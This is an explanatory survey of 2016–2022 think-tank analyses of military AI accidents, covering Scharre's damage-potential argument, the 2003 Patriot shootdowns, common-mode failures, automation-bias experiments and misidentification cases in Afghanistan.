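# Think-tank analyses of military AI accidents and escalation, 2016–2022

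## Who studied military AI accidents, and the terms they used

A military AI accident is an unplanned failure of a military system that depends on artificial intelligence (AI). For example, an air-defense battery might fire on a friendly plane, or a program that sorts drone video might label a farm truck as a tank. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers at a few American policy institutes studied how such failures could happen, how much harm they could do, and whether one could push hostile states into a war neither wanted. The main institutes were RAND, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), CNA and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

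### The four organizations and their money

RAND covers the widest range of subjects of the four, from health care and education to national security. It is a nonprofit, founded in 1948, that does research for government agencies, foundations, universities and companies. RAND (2022) told a House committee that it ran four federally funded research and development centers, which are independent institutes that do studies for a government sponsor. Three of them work under contract for the Defense Department, one each for the Army, the Air Force and the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

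*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn 2018), RAND's main paper on the subject, came from a project that RAND's own Center for Global Risk and Security started. Private gifts and RAND's operating income paid for the project, though the operating income is hardly independent of the defense world, given RAND's clients. Officials from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department attended the project's last workshop.

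CNAS is a Washington think tank. The MacArthur Foundation, a private charity, funded its Ethical Autonomy Project, which began with a primer, *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015). The project later produced the report most relevant here, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016). CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the report's conclusions are Scharre's own. CNAS was linked to the Defense Department partly through people such as Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy who wrote *Technology Roulette*, a CNAS report on technological risk.

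CNA, in Arlington, Virginia, takes its name from the Center for Naval Analyses, and its AI work had the most direct military funding. Lewis wrote *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018) under a federal contract. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen wrote *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (2021) under the same contract and named the Office of Naval Research as their sponsor. Lewis's *AI Safety* (2019) set out a plan addressed to the Navy.

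CSET is the newest of these think tanks. Muehlhauser (2019) announced its launch in February 2019 in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, and Georgetown University announced in *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* that the center would be housed in its Walsh School of Foreign Service. The founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency. CSET's main funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Its first grant was $55 million over five years, and two more in 2021 brought the total to about $102 million.

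Open Philanthropy, which funded CSET, was concerned about AI accidents before the center published anything. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019), its staff endorsed Danzig's complaint that national security officials confuse technological superiority with safety, and they ranked accidents among the most important potential risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy had also paid for outreach about Danzig's report. Helen Toner, CSET's first director of strategy, came from Open Philanthropy and later co-wrote the center's brief on accidents, *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), which warned that the harm from malfunctions would grow as machine learning spread. CSET's choice of topic is therefore not independent evidence that the topic is important, though this doesn't make the brief wrong.

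### The reports and the evidence in them

| Date | Author and organization | Type of document | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Scharre, CNAS | Report | How does the risk of using autonomous weapons differ from that of other weapons? |
| 2018 | Geist and Lohn, RAND | Perspective (a short expert paper) | Could AI make nuclear war more or less likely by 2040? |
| August 2018 | Lewis, CNA | Occasional paper | How do the real risks of AI in war compare with the ones people usually discuss? |
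| September 2019 | Lewis, CNA | Action plan | What should the Navy do first about AI safety? |
| July 2021 | Arnold and Toner, CSET | Policy brief | What accidents could machine learning cause, and which policies would reduce them? |
| December 2021 | Stumborg and colleagues, CNA | Research memorandum | What should officials check before they hand a decision to an autonomous system? |

Most of these authors argued from past cases, imagined scenarios or expert discussion rather than experiments. This was partly unavoidable. As Scharre acknowledged in 2016, autonomous weapons for the most part did not exist, so there was no record of their failures. He narrowed his question accordingly, leaving aside law and morality and assuming a weapon that works properly under most conditions. Arnold and Toner's scenarios are hypothetical, but they extend trends already visible in deployed AI and older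 technology.

Geist and Lohn relied mainly on three workshops in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 anonymous participants, and added one calculation from earlier RAND work on targeting mobile missiles. They cautioned that the AI engineers who took part probably cared more about safety than their profession does in general, which makes agreement among them weaker evidence of expert opinion.

Stumborg and colleagues read hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons and identified 565 possible sources of risk. They phrased each as a question and grouped the questions under 13 headings. The list is a thorough record of what people had worried about by 2021, but it does not show how often any of these problems occurs.

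### Directive 3000.09 and the forms of human control

Much of the vocabulary in these reports follows a Pentagon rule older than any of them. On 21 November 2012 Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), no country had announced a policy on fully autonomous weapons before. (A revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has since replaced it.)

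One of the directive's two stated purposes is to make failures that could lead to unintended engagements less likely and less harmful. An unintended engagement is a use of force that harms people or damages objects the operators did not mean to attack, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The causes of failure in the glossary range from coding errors and human mistakes to jamming, decoys and enemy hacking, so an accident in this sense can be caused by an opponent.

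The Department of Defense classified weapons by whether a human or the weapon picks the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human approval. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a human has chosen or approved. The classification can depend on how crews use a weapon as well as on its hardware. For example, a "fire and forget" missile that finds its own way to the target counts as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that its seeker will detect only the chosen target when it switches on.

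The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires senior review for some of them. Semi-autonomous weapons go through the usual approval process. So do two kinds of autonomous systems: human-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attack without selecting people as targets, and systems that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic attacks on equipment. Any other autonomous weapon needs approval from two under secretaries and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development and again before fielding. All of these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the department did not define. Stumborg and colleagues reported in December 2021, nine years after the directive was issued, that nobody had yet proposed a weapon that needed the senior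 review.

Researchers usually describe human control by where the person stands in relation to "the loop", the machine's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Scharre and Horowitz distinguished three arrangements:

- With a human in the loop, the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for a person before it continues.
- With a human on the loop, the machine carries on by itself while a person watches and can step in.
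- With a human out of the loop, the machine carries on and nobody can intervene. A thermostat in an empty house works this way, and the owner learns how it performed on coming home.

Scharre and Horowitz found that at least 30 countries had defensive weapons with a supervised mode, in which a human is on the loop, for attacks that arrive too fast for a person to respond. Under the directive's definition, these are already autonomous weapons because they can select and fire on targets without further approval. Scharre, however, stated that autonomous weapons generally did not exist. The disagreement is more about words than facts. He and Horowitz thought that a definition broad enough to include many existing weapons would miss what worried people about future ones. The definition still matters for evidence, because the record of supervised defenses is one of the few places to look for real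 failures.

### From written rules to machine learning

Autonomy in this sense does not depend on how intelligent a machine is. A naval mine has no human in the loop, yet its trigger may be a simple mechanical switch. Directive 3000.09 does not mention artificial intelligence or machine learning. By 2016, though, machine learning had changed what autonomous systems might be able to do.

In rule-based automation, engineers write down what the machine should do in each situation. To make a program recognize tanks, they might specify the shape of a turret, the length of a gun barrel and the heat of an engine. If a tank is under a camouflage net that they didn't anticipate, the rules may fail, but an engineer can usually read the code and find out why.

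With machine learning, engineers instead collect many labeled examples, perhaps thousands of pictures with and without tanks, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers match the labels, so nobody writes a rule for recognizing a tank. Lewis stressed that success depends on the quality of the training data as well as the design of the algorithm. If every tank in the pictures stood on sand, the program may learn to recognize sand. Because the rule emerges from training, an engineer may be unable to predict a system's behavior by inspecting its code.

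Neither approach was new. Geist and Lohn trace the "symbolic" school, which tried to program human reasoning directly, to the 1950s. They note that neural networks, which learn from data and are loosely modeled on the brain, supplanted it after the 1980s. Neither approach did especially well outside laboratories in the 20th century. Larger datasets and faster computers then made networks with many layers far more capable, but the older methods never disappeared. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world champion at the board game Go, combined such networks with a conventional search through possible moves.

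Defense interest grew along with these results. In November 2014 Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, commissioned a study of the obstacles to wider military use of autonomy. Through its "Third Offset" strategy, the department sought a military edge over rivals from AI and other technologies. In November 2015 Russian television showed plans for a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a thermonuclear warhead. The drone would need some autonomy because radio contact is difficult under water. *The New York Times* (2016) reported in late February that low-cost sensors and new AI techniques were making weapons that kill without human intervention increasingly practical. Diplomats had begun to discuss such weapons at the United Nations in 2014.

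### Accidents, escalation and strategic stability

An accident need not make a conflict worse. In 1983 a malfunction in the Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack that did not exist, and no retaliation followed. Escalation is a separate event. RAND researchers in *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study, defined it as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. They distinguished three ways it can happen:

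| Type | What happens | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate escalation | Leaders cross a threshold more or less on purpose, expecting to gain by it | Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare against Britain in the First World War |
| Inadvertent escalation | Leaders act on purpose but do not realize that the enemy will see a threshold crossed | The advance of United Nations forces into North Korea in 1950, which brought China into the war |
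| Accidental escalation | The triggering act itself was a mistake, or national leaders never intended it | German bombers hitting London in error on 24 August 1940 |

The distinction matters because each type of escalation has different remedies. Threats can deter deliberate escalation but not inadvertent escalation, because leaders who escalate inadvertently do not know they are making a choice. A clearer understanding of the other side's thresholds helps prevent inadvertent escalation, while reliable equipment, sound rules of engagement and training help prevent accidents. In practice, one type can lead to another. Britain answered the accidental bombing of London with a deliberate raid on Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. An AI system could start such a chain with a mistake, or it could produce a false report on which leaders then act deliberately.

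Very few wars have broken out without policymakers' authorization (CNAS 2024), which is a fair reason not to treat every incident as the brink of catastrophe. But this is stronger evidence against accidental war than against inadvertent escalation, because China's leaders authorized their entry into the Korean War and the United States failed to foresee it.

The central term for nuclear weapons is strategic stability, which Geist and Lohn define as a condition in which adversaries have no significant incentive to act provocatively. It rests largely on second-strike forces, which are nuclear weapons, typically on submarines or mobile launchers, that a state expects to survive an enemy's first attack and can use to retaliate. If both sides have these forces, neither gains anything by launching a surprise attack.

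Geist and Lohn distinguish three kinds of stability. First-strike stability is protection against a surprise attack, crisis stability is the ability to get through a confrontation without its growing into war, and arms race stability means that neither side has a military advantage to exploit. These aims can conflict. A guarantee of massive, automatic retaliation is an excellent deterrent to a surprise attack, but they call it "a recipe for disaster" in the middle of a crisis, when forces are moving and signals are easy to misread.

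## How one flaw in an autonomous weapon could cause many wrong attacks

An accident's effect on a crisis depends partly on its size, because a government can explain one stray missile to a rival more easily than fifty. Scharre's 2016 report focused on that difference. He accepted that an autonomous weapon might make fewer mistakes than a person. But he worried that a faulty one could repeat its mistake until somebody stopped it or it ran out of ammunition, and that other weapons with the same software could be doing the same elsewhere.

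### The parts of damage potential

Scharre wrote that to control an autonomous system, an operator must be able to predict what it will do in a particular place, including where it will fail, and correct it when the prediction is wrong. Complexity makes prediction harder. Scharre cited an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing can sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter runs on more than 20 million lines, so even the best rates would leave 2,000 to 10,000 errors, most of them presumably harmless. Other faults appear only in conditions that nobody tested. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment, all their onboard computers shut down.

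Testing cannot find every such flaw, so the harm depends heavily on how soon someone can correct a failing weapon. Damage potential is the harm a failing system could do before a human can correct it. To assess it, Scharre first considered the hazard of the task, which depends on the payload, the targets and the surroundings. A weapon that drops 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one that fires a taser, and a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets radars.

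The time between the failure and its correction is short if the weapon waits for approval before each attack. It is longer if a supervisor has to notice the problem and work out what to do, and it may last the whole mission if nobody can reach the weapon. The harm done in that time depends on how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

Scharre gave no formula, but his factors imply that the number of wrong attacks one weapon can make is limited by its stock of ammunition or by its rate of attack multiplied by the time to correction, whichever is smaller. Suppose a drone carries six missiles and, because of a fault, fires one a minute at friendly vehicles. It will make three wrong attacks if its supervisor stops it after three minutes, and will fire all six missiles if nobody can reach it for an hour. Twenty drones with the same fault could make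 120 wrong attacks.

Scharre called this last figure, the total for all weapons of one type in use at once, the aggregate damage potential. He thought it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers across a battlefield would make the same mistake in the same way. Copies of one program will do so if they meet the same conditions. This contrast is slightly overstated, since soldiers with the same training and the same bad information can also make the same mistake.

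### The same targeting error in four weapons

To isolate the effect of autonomy, Scharre compared four weapons that attack radars. He supposed that all four used the same sensor and software, which began to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. Two of them are real. HARM is an American missile that a crew fires at a known or likely radar. Harpy circles over an area until it finds a radar and then dives into it. The other two are hypothetical drones that carry missiles and fly home afterwards.

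| Weapon | Who picks the target | How long it can search | Wrong attacks the error could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM (semi-autonomous) | The crew, before launch | About 4.5 minutes of flight | One per launch |
| Harpy (autonomous) | The weapon, within an area | More than 2.5 hours | One per launch |
| Semi-autonomous drone | A remote operator approves each target | Hours, over a wide area | One per approval |
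| Autonomous drone | The weapon | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

With HARM, the error matters only if a friendly or civilian object lies within the seeker's narrow view during the short time the seeker is on. Harpy has far more time and space to find a wrong target, even if its warhead is no bigger. Its crew can stop launching more but may be unable to recall those already in the air. The semi-autonomous drone can search as widely as Harpy, but an operator, who might see a picture of the target and its surroundings, must approve each missile launch. The autonomous drone could keep attacking wrong targets over thousands of miles until it ran out of missiles.

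The comparison supports Scharre's main point, that the same error can do very different amounts of harm depending on who approves each attack. But it depends on the operator of the semi-autonomous drone noticing when a target is wrong. Scharre conceded in a footnote that approval is a formality unless the operator has enough information to make a real decision. Harpy also looks safer in the table than it might be in practice, because a unit that has launched ten before noticing the error may have made ten wrong attacks, as many as one autonomous drone with ten missiles.

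Autonomy would also let commanders launch a weapon before deciding to use force. A Harpy cannot return, so launching one is already a decision to use force. But a commander could send an autonomous armed drone on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting. If the drone then attacked a real enemy radar, it might start a war even though its software had worked correctly.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

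Since the drones did not exist, Scharre looked for evidence in accidents with other complex machines. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accident" for an accident that is rare but, over time, inevitable in a complex system whose parts affect each other quickly. His standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve closed in the emergency cooling system, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed it. Then a relief valve stuck open, and its warning light failed. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

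Scharre's military example is the Patriot, the US Army's main defense against aircraft and missiles. According to MIT Technology Review, its computers classify what the radar tracks and show the results to the crew as icons on a screen. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot's job was to shoot down ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, wrote that the Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

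The first shootdown happened on the night of 22–23 March 2003, according to the British date reported in The Register (2004) (Scharre gives 24 March). The Patriot's computer classified a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system, with which friendly aircraft answer a coded radio signal, should have exposed the mistake, but it failed. The Patriot was in a semi-autonomous mode and needed human approval to fire. Its crew accepted the computer's classification and approved firing, and the two men in the Tornado died.

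The Army then kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile. Scharre wrote that there was no missile and that the track probably came from electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the system from standby to ready. He or she either did not know that it was set to fire automatically or forgot this under pressure. It fired at once, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Scharre suggested that the interceptor's seeker may have picked up the plane by chance.

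Hawley (2007) had earlier given a different account in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory. He wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile, which the Defense Science Board's summary also implies. Hawley may have changed his mind, since Scharre cited correspondence with him for the possibility that the seeker had found the plane by chance. If the plane merely strayed into the path of a missile fired at nothing, the accident was a fluke and would probably not recur, as Scharre thought. But if the computer mistook the plane for a missile, the Patriot misclassified friendly aircraft twice in 11 days, and the danger of a repeated error was greater than he allowed.

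American Patriots made 11 engagements in the war, nine against Iraqi missiles and two that hit friendly aircraft. Mistakes therefore made up 18 percent of engagements, which is a measure of how far anyone could trust a Patriot's firing decision. The Defense Science Board compared the same two losses with about 60 batteries and 41,000 coalition flights. By that comparison, the risk to a pilot was roughly one loss per 20,000 flights.

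The two figures differ so much because almost everything in the sky was friendly. The board counted about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If a system mistook only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would report about ten false missiles over 41,000 flights, alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that believed every report would be wrong about half the time. The board pointed out that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, which its crews were not facing.

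Investigators blamed different things. US Central Command blamed a faulty IFF transponder on the Tornado and found that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. British officials also pointed to inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology. The Defense Science Board wrote that IFF had already performed poorly in many training exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It added that Patriot batteries were so poorly linked to other radars and headquarters that one could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.

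According to Hawley and his colleagues, operational tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but this knowledge did not reach training or tactics. After the Patriot's seeming success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, its users came to value reacting quickly and trusting the system without question. Crews practiced fixed drills more than judgment, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) similarly reported that training had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft had decayed.

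The Patriot is a less clear-cut example of a normal accident than Scharre suggested. In Perrow's theory, nobody could have foreseen the dangerous combination of failures. But the Army had seen both the misclassifications and the IFF failures before the war, and Scharre himself called the IFF failure and the crew's misplaced trust preventable. The F/A-18 case fits the theory better, at least in Scharre's account. The Tornado case looks more like ordinary neglect, which better management could have corrected.

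### How rare errors add up

Scharre used a hypothetical weapon to show how a low error rate can still produce many errors. Policymakers would probably refuse to deploy the weapon if testers told them it had a 1-in-10 chance of hitting friendly forces, but they might think it safe if the chance were 1 in 10,000. However, the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, one million encounters would produce an expected 100 errors.

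If each encounter goes wrong with probability *p*, the chance that *n* encounters all go right is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 1/10,000, the chance of at least one error is about 1 percent after 100 encounters, 10 percent after 1,000, 63 percent after 10,000 and more than 99.9 percent after 100,000.

Accidents are inevitable in this sense, but it is a rather weak one. For any error rate above zero, the probability of an accident approaches 1 as *n* grows, whether the weapon is excellent or bad. A commander needs to know how soon to expect an accident. The real Patriot also had a far lower error rate than the invented weapon. Its two shootdowns in several million observations amount to less than one in a million, though they were enough to alarm the Army.

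Commanders may not know *p* either. After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely a fatal failure was. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. The loss of Columbia fewer than 100 missions later suggests the engineers were closer.

A more serious problem is that the formula treats encounters as independent, meaning that one error doesn't make another more likely. This assumption fails when weapons share software. For example, 1,000 identical weapons that each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing on a given day will average 0.1 failures a day. If the failures are independent, at least one weapon fails on about 9.5 percent of days, two or more fail on about one day in 200, and ten failures on the same day are practically impossible. If the failures instead occur when one rare condition,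 such as an unfamiliar radar signal, triggers the same flaw in every weapon, the average is still 0.1 failures a day, but all 1,000 weapons fail together on one day in 10,000 and none fail on the other days.

So for a given average, shared software makes accidents rarer than the formula predicts but much larger. It also makes a clean record less reassuring. In the second case, the 1,000 weapons would have about a 90 percent chance of getting through 1,000 days without a single failure, and the danger would be the same on the next day. An enemy who discovers the flaw will try to trigger it by hacking the weapon, feeding it false data or exploiting its predictable behavior, and a failure rate measured in peacetime tests is a poor guide to how often that would happen.

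In engineering, a common-mode failure occurs when one cause makes several seemingly independent systems fail together. Scharre's example is the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. In 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and its backup generators started as planned. The earthquake also caused a tsunami more than 40 feet high, which then came over the 30-foot flood walls and disabled 12 of the 13 generators. Engineers had prepared for an earthquake, a power cut and a flood separately, but not for all three together.

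Safeguards within a single weapon can depend on each other in the same way. Before the Patriot could shoot down the Tornado, its classification software, the IFF system and the crew all had to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each failed once in 100 times, independently of the others. All three would then fail together once in a million times. But the crew relied largely on what the computer displayed. If a crew approves 90 percent of the false labels it sees, its check adds very little protection, and the combined chance rises to 1/100 × 1/100 × 9/10, or 90 in a million.

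### Whether a person can act as the fail-safe

Scharre recommended keeping a person in the loop wherever possible. He distinguished three jobs that people can do in attacks today: operating the weapon, judging whether an attack is morally acceptable, and acting as a fail-safe by stopping an attack that is going wrong. One American airman did all three at once during the Kosovo war in April 1999. He was steering a bomb by its camera toward a supposed radar site in Serbia when the outline of a church appeared. Three seconds before impact, he steered the bomb away into an empty field.

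Automation could take over the first job and leave the others to people. Scharre's model for this was C-RAM, an American system that protects bases from rockets and mortar shells. It tracks incoming fire and automatically marks zones around friendly aircraft where it will not shoot. A person still checks that each target is a rocket or shell before authorizing fire. This check can stop the system between one attack and the next, so a single error need not lead to a series of wrong attacks.

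This depends on a working radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. Scharre described three possible rules for a drone that loses contact. It could attack only targets that people had already approved, attack those targets and use limited force to defend itself, or attack any new target it found. He doubted that militaries would often need the third rule, because short-range, jam-resistant radios would usually let someone in a nearby vehicle approve targets.

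The Patriot shootdowns show the limits of the remedy. Scharre wrote that humans were in the loop for both, but by his own definitions this is true only of the Tornado shootdown. The battery that hit the F/A-18 was set to fire unless someone stopped it, so its crew was on the loop. The F/A-18 shootdown is therefore arguably one of the few recorded cases of an autonomous weapon attacking the wrong target.

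Scharre argued that people nonetheless kept two accidents from becoming mass friendly fire, because they regained control and stopped the system. This is plausible, though nobody can check what an unsupervised Patriot would have done. But the correction was slow. The day after the Tornado was lost, another Patriot locked its radar onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired back and destroyed the radar. Nine days later, a Patriot shot down the F/A-18. The standby order meant to prevent a repeat contributed to this, because switching the system to ready now amounted to an order to fire. The crews did not prevent either shootdown. The Army adjusted its procedures between accidents, but this took days, which would be far too slow to help against a weapon that can fire several times a minute.

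Scharre used chess as evidence that people and machines work better together. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997 and then promoted a form of the game in which a human and a computer play as a team. Scharre wrote that such teams played better than either alone. But his source was a 2013 blog post by the economist Tyler Cowen, and the post's title suggested that this might soon change. Scharre accepted in a footnote that humans added nothing in very fast games, and he expected that computers would eventually need no human help at any speed.

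Chess has since moved far in that direction. Today's engines play far above the level of any human champion, and a player who overrules one will usually make the move worse, so the claim is out of date as a description of chess. The case for a human fail-safe does not depend on it, however. A chess engine sees the whole board and the rules never change, so only skill counts. The airman over Serbia, by contrast, was useful because he recognized something that the people who chose the target had missed. A person helps most when he or she has information that the machine lacks and does not simply repeat its errors.

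### Evidence on automation bias since 2016

Automation bias is uncritical trust in what an automated system reports or recommends. It threatens the remedy of keeping a person in the loop, because that person ends up confirming the machine's mistakes. Following Hawley, Scharre found this bias in the Patriot crews and wanted training that made operators exercise judgment. He later warned in an interview with Breaking Defense that having a person in the loop can itself make people complacent about a system's safety.

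*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET brief by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), compares the Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, a broadly similar system. Both can identify targets automatically and have a mode in which they fire without approval while a person watches. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default. The Navy, however, assigned several sailors to identify each radar track, even when Aegis could do it alone, and a 1991 manual warned them that their IFF equipment might be malfunctioning.

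But the Navy's approach had already failed once. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a descending military one. Comparing two services and a handful of disasters cannot prove that doctrine caused any of them. It does suggest that training crews to distrust a machine reduces one kind of error at the risk of another, which is rejecting the machine's advice even when it is reliable. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion.

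Experiments can measure both tendencies. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant had seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion that was randomly correct or incorrect, and in most rounds participants could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's knowledge of AI and their familiarity and experience with it.

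Trust in the AI first rose with this background and then fell. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that they learn its limits as they learn more. The differences are modest, and changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. The participants were members of the public without military training.

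In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) then gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared the results with those of 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's features, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. These shares appear to include trials in which the AI was right. In a regression limited to trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, AI background and practice scores, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

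This is the most direct evidence so far that military users need not be especially prone to automation bias, but it has limits. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more common. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly. The public identified only 52 percent, barely better than guessing between two answers, and so had good reason to take advice. The regression adjusts for this, but the design does not show whether the difference came from training or from the kind of person who enters West Point. The study also left out errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

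Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin reported that each group rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and read this as widespread algorithm aversion. That figure is doubtful because the number of trials is about what one would expect if they had counted every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the participant's first answer already matched the advice. Participants who kept a correct first answer in those rounds did not reject the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledged that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

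It is less clear how far the cadets' result applies to a Patriot crew. The cadets could compare the wings and tail in a picture with a guide, but a Patriot operator sees an icon that the computer has already labeled and often has no separate view of the aircraft. The operator also works under threat of attack and may spend long hours with nothing to do. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading*, a 2026 opinion piece in Military Times, argued that a person who only approves a machine's actions soon stops paying attention and in time loses the skill to supervise it. The article offers more argument than data, but the decay of skills among Patriot officers before 2003 is consistent with it. The cadets' survey experiment had only ten rounds, so it could not detect a change that takes years.

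### Submarine safety as a model

Researchers who study high-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carrier crews, argue that training and procedures may let a disciplined organization operate even very dangerous machines safely. High-reliability organizations run hazardous systems with few accidents, and their members expect failure, study near misses and keep changing how they work. This argument is the main reply to Perrow, and Scharre took it seriously.

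His example was SUBSAFE, a safety program the US Navy created after the submarine *Thresher* sank in an accident in 1963. It controls design, materials, construction and testing throughout a submarine's life. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Over the next 40 years it lost only one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Submarines also changed greatly over those decades, so the program may not account for all of the improvement.

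Scharre answered that this success would be hard to copy. Submariners are a small and unusual community, and most of the American military does not work to their standard. Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. Even nuclear weapons, which are obviously dangerous, have not always been handled carefully. In 2007 a US Air Force bomber flew between two bases carrying six nuclear weapons without the crew's knowledge, and nobody on the ground noticed until the next day. Scharre feared that militaries would take less care with autonomous weapons, because their precision makes them seem safe. He judged it effectively impossible to apply SUBSAFE's standards to all such weapons across many services and countries.

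The Pentagon already reviews the safety of new weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017), Hall, then an analyst for the Joint Staff, explained that any munition for use in joint operations must pass a joint safety review, whose first stage should be complete before full engineering development begins. He thought this process could cover autonomous weapons with minor changes. But he agreed with Scharre that operational risk grows with complexity, and that operators find it increasingly hard to predict how a system will behave against an enemy who adapts.

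Scharre's answer is strong against the idea that good management could make autonomous weapons safe everywhere, but weaker against a proposal limited to one navy and one type of weapon. That navy could hold the weapon to SUBSAFE's standards when deciding whether to field it, whatever other services or countries did. It could also limit how many of the weapons run the same software at once, how much ammunition each carries and how long each can operate without human contact. These limits would reduce the potential damage even if the error rate stayed the same. They would also make the weapon less useful in a fight, and a military that fears losing may not accept them.

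## How accidents arise in the wider process of using force

Scharre considered how much harm a weapon could do before somebody stopped it. Larry Lewis, who directed CNA's Center for Autonomy and AI, started instead with cases in which American forces had attacked the wrong people. In *Redefining Human Control* (CNA, March 2018), he argued that a weapon is only one part of a longer process. Commanders set rules and priorities, intelligence staff gather information, planners position forces, and others identify targets and review the results. Any of these stages can introduce a mistake that leads to a mistaken attack or provide a safeguard that prevents one.

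Lewis was addressing diplomats at the United Nations, many of whom saw human control as the remedy, above all control over the final decision to fire. CNA (2018) called this approach "too narrow" when it announced the report.

### Wrong attacks with a person in control

Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, according to CNA. In these cases, troops hit the people they aimed at but had mistaken them for enemies. In May 2011, soldiers at a mountain post in Kunar province saw four people moving rocks on a nearby ridge. Insurgents had attacked the post every day for a week. One of the four seemed to have a weapon slung over the back, and none wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men. In fact they were girls cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. The attack killed one girl and wounded four.

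An incident in Uruzgan province in February 2010 shows how an error can build up before anyone fires. An American team on the ground had received intelligence warning of an attack, and the crew of a Predator drone watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. The passengers stopped to pray, and the vehicles then drove away until they were 12 kilometers from the team. Imagery analysts at another site reported that children were present and generally described the group as less threatening than the drone crew did. But the analysts could speak only to the drone crew, and the team on the ground never heard their report of children. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties.

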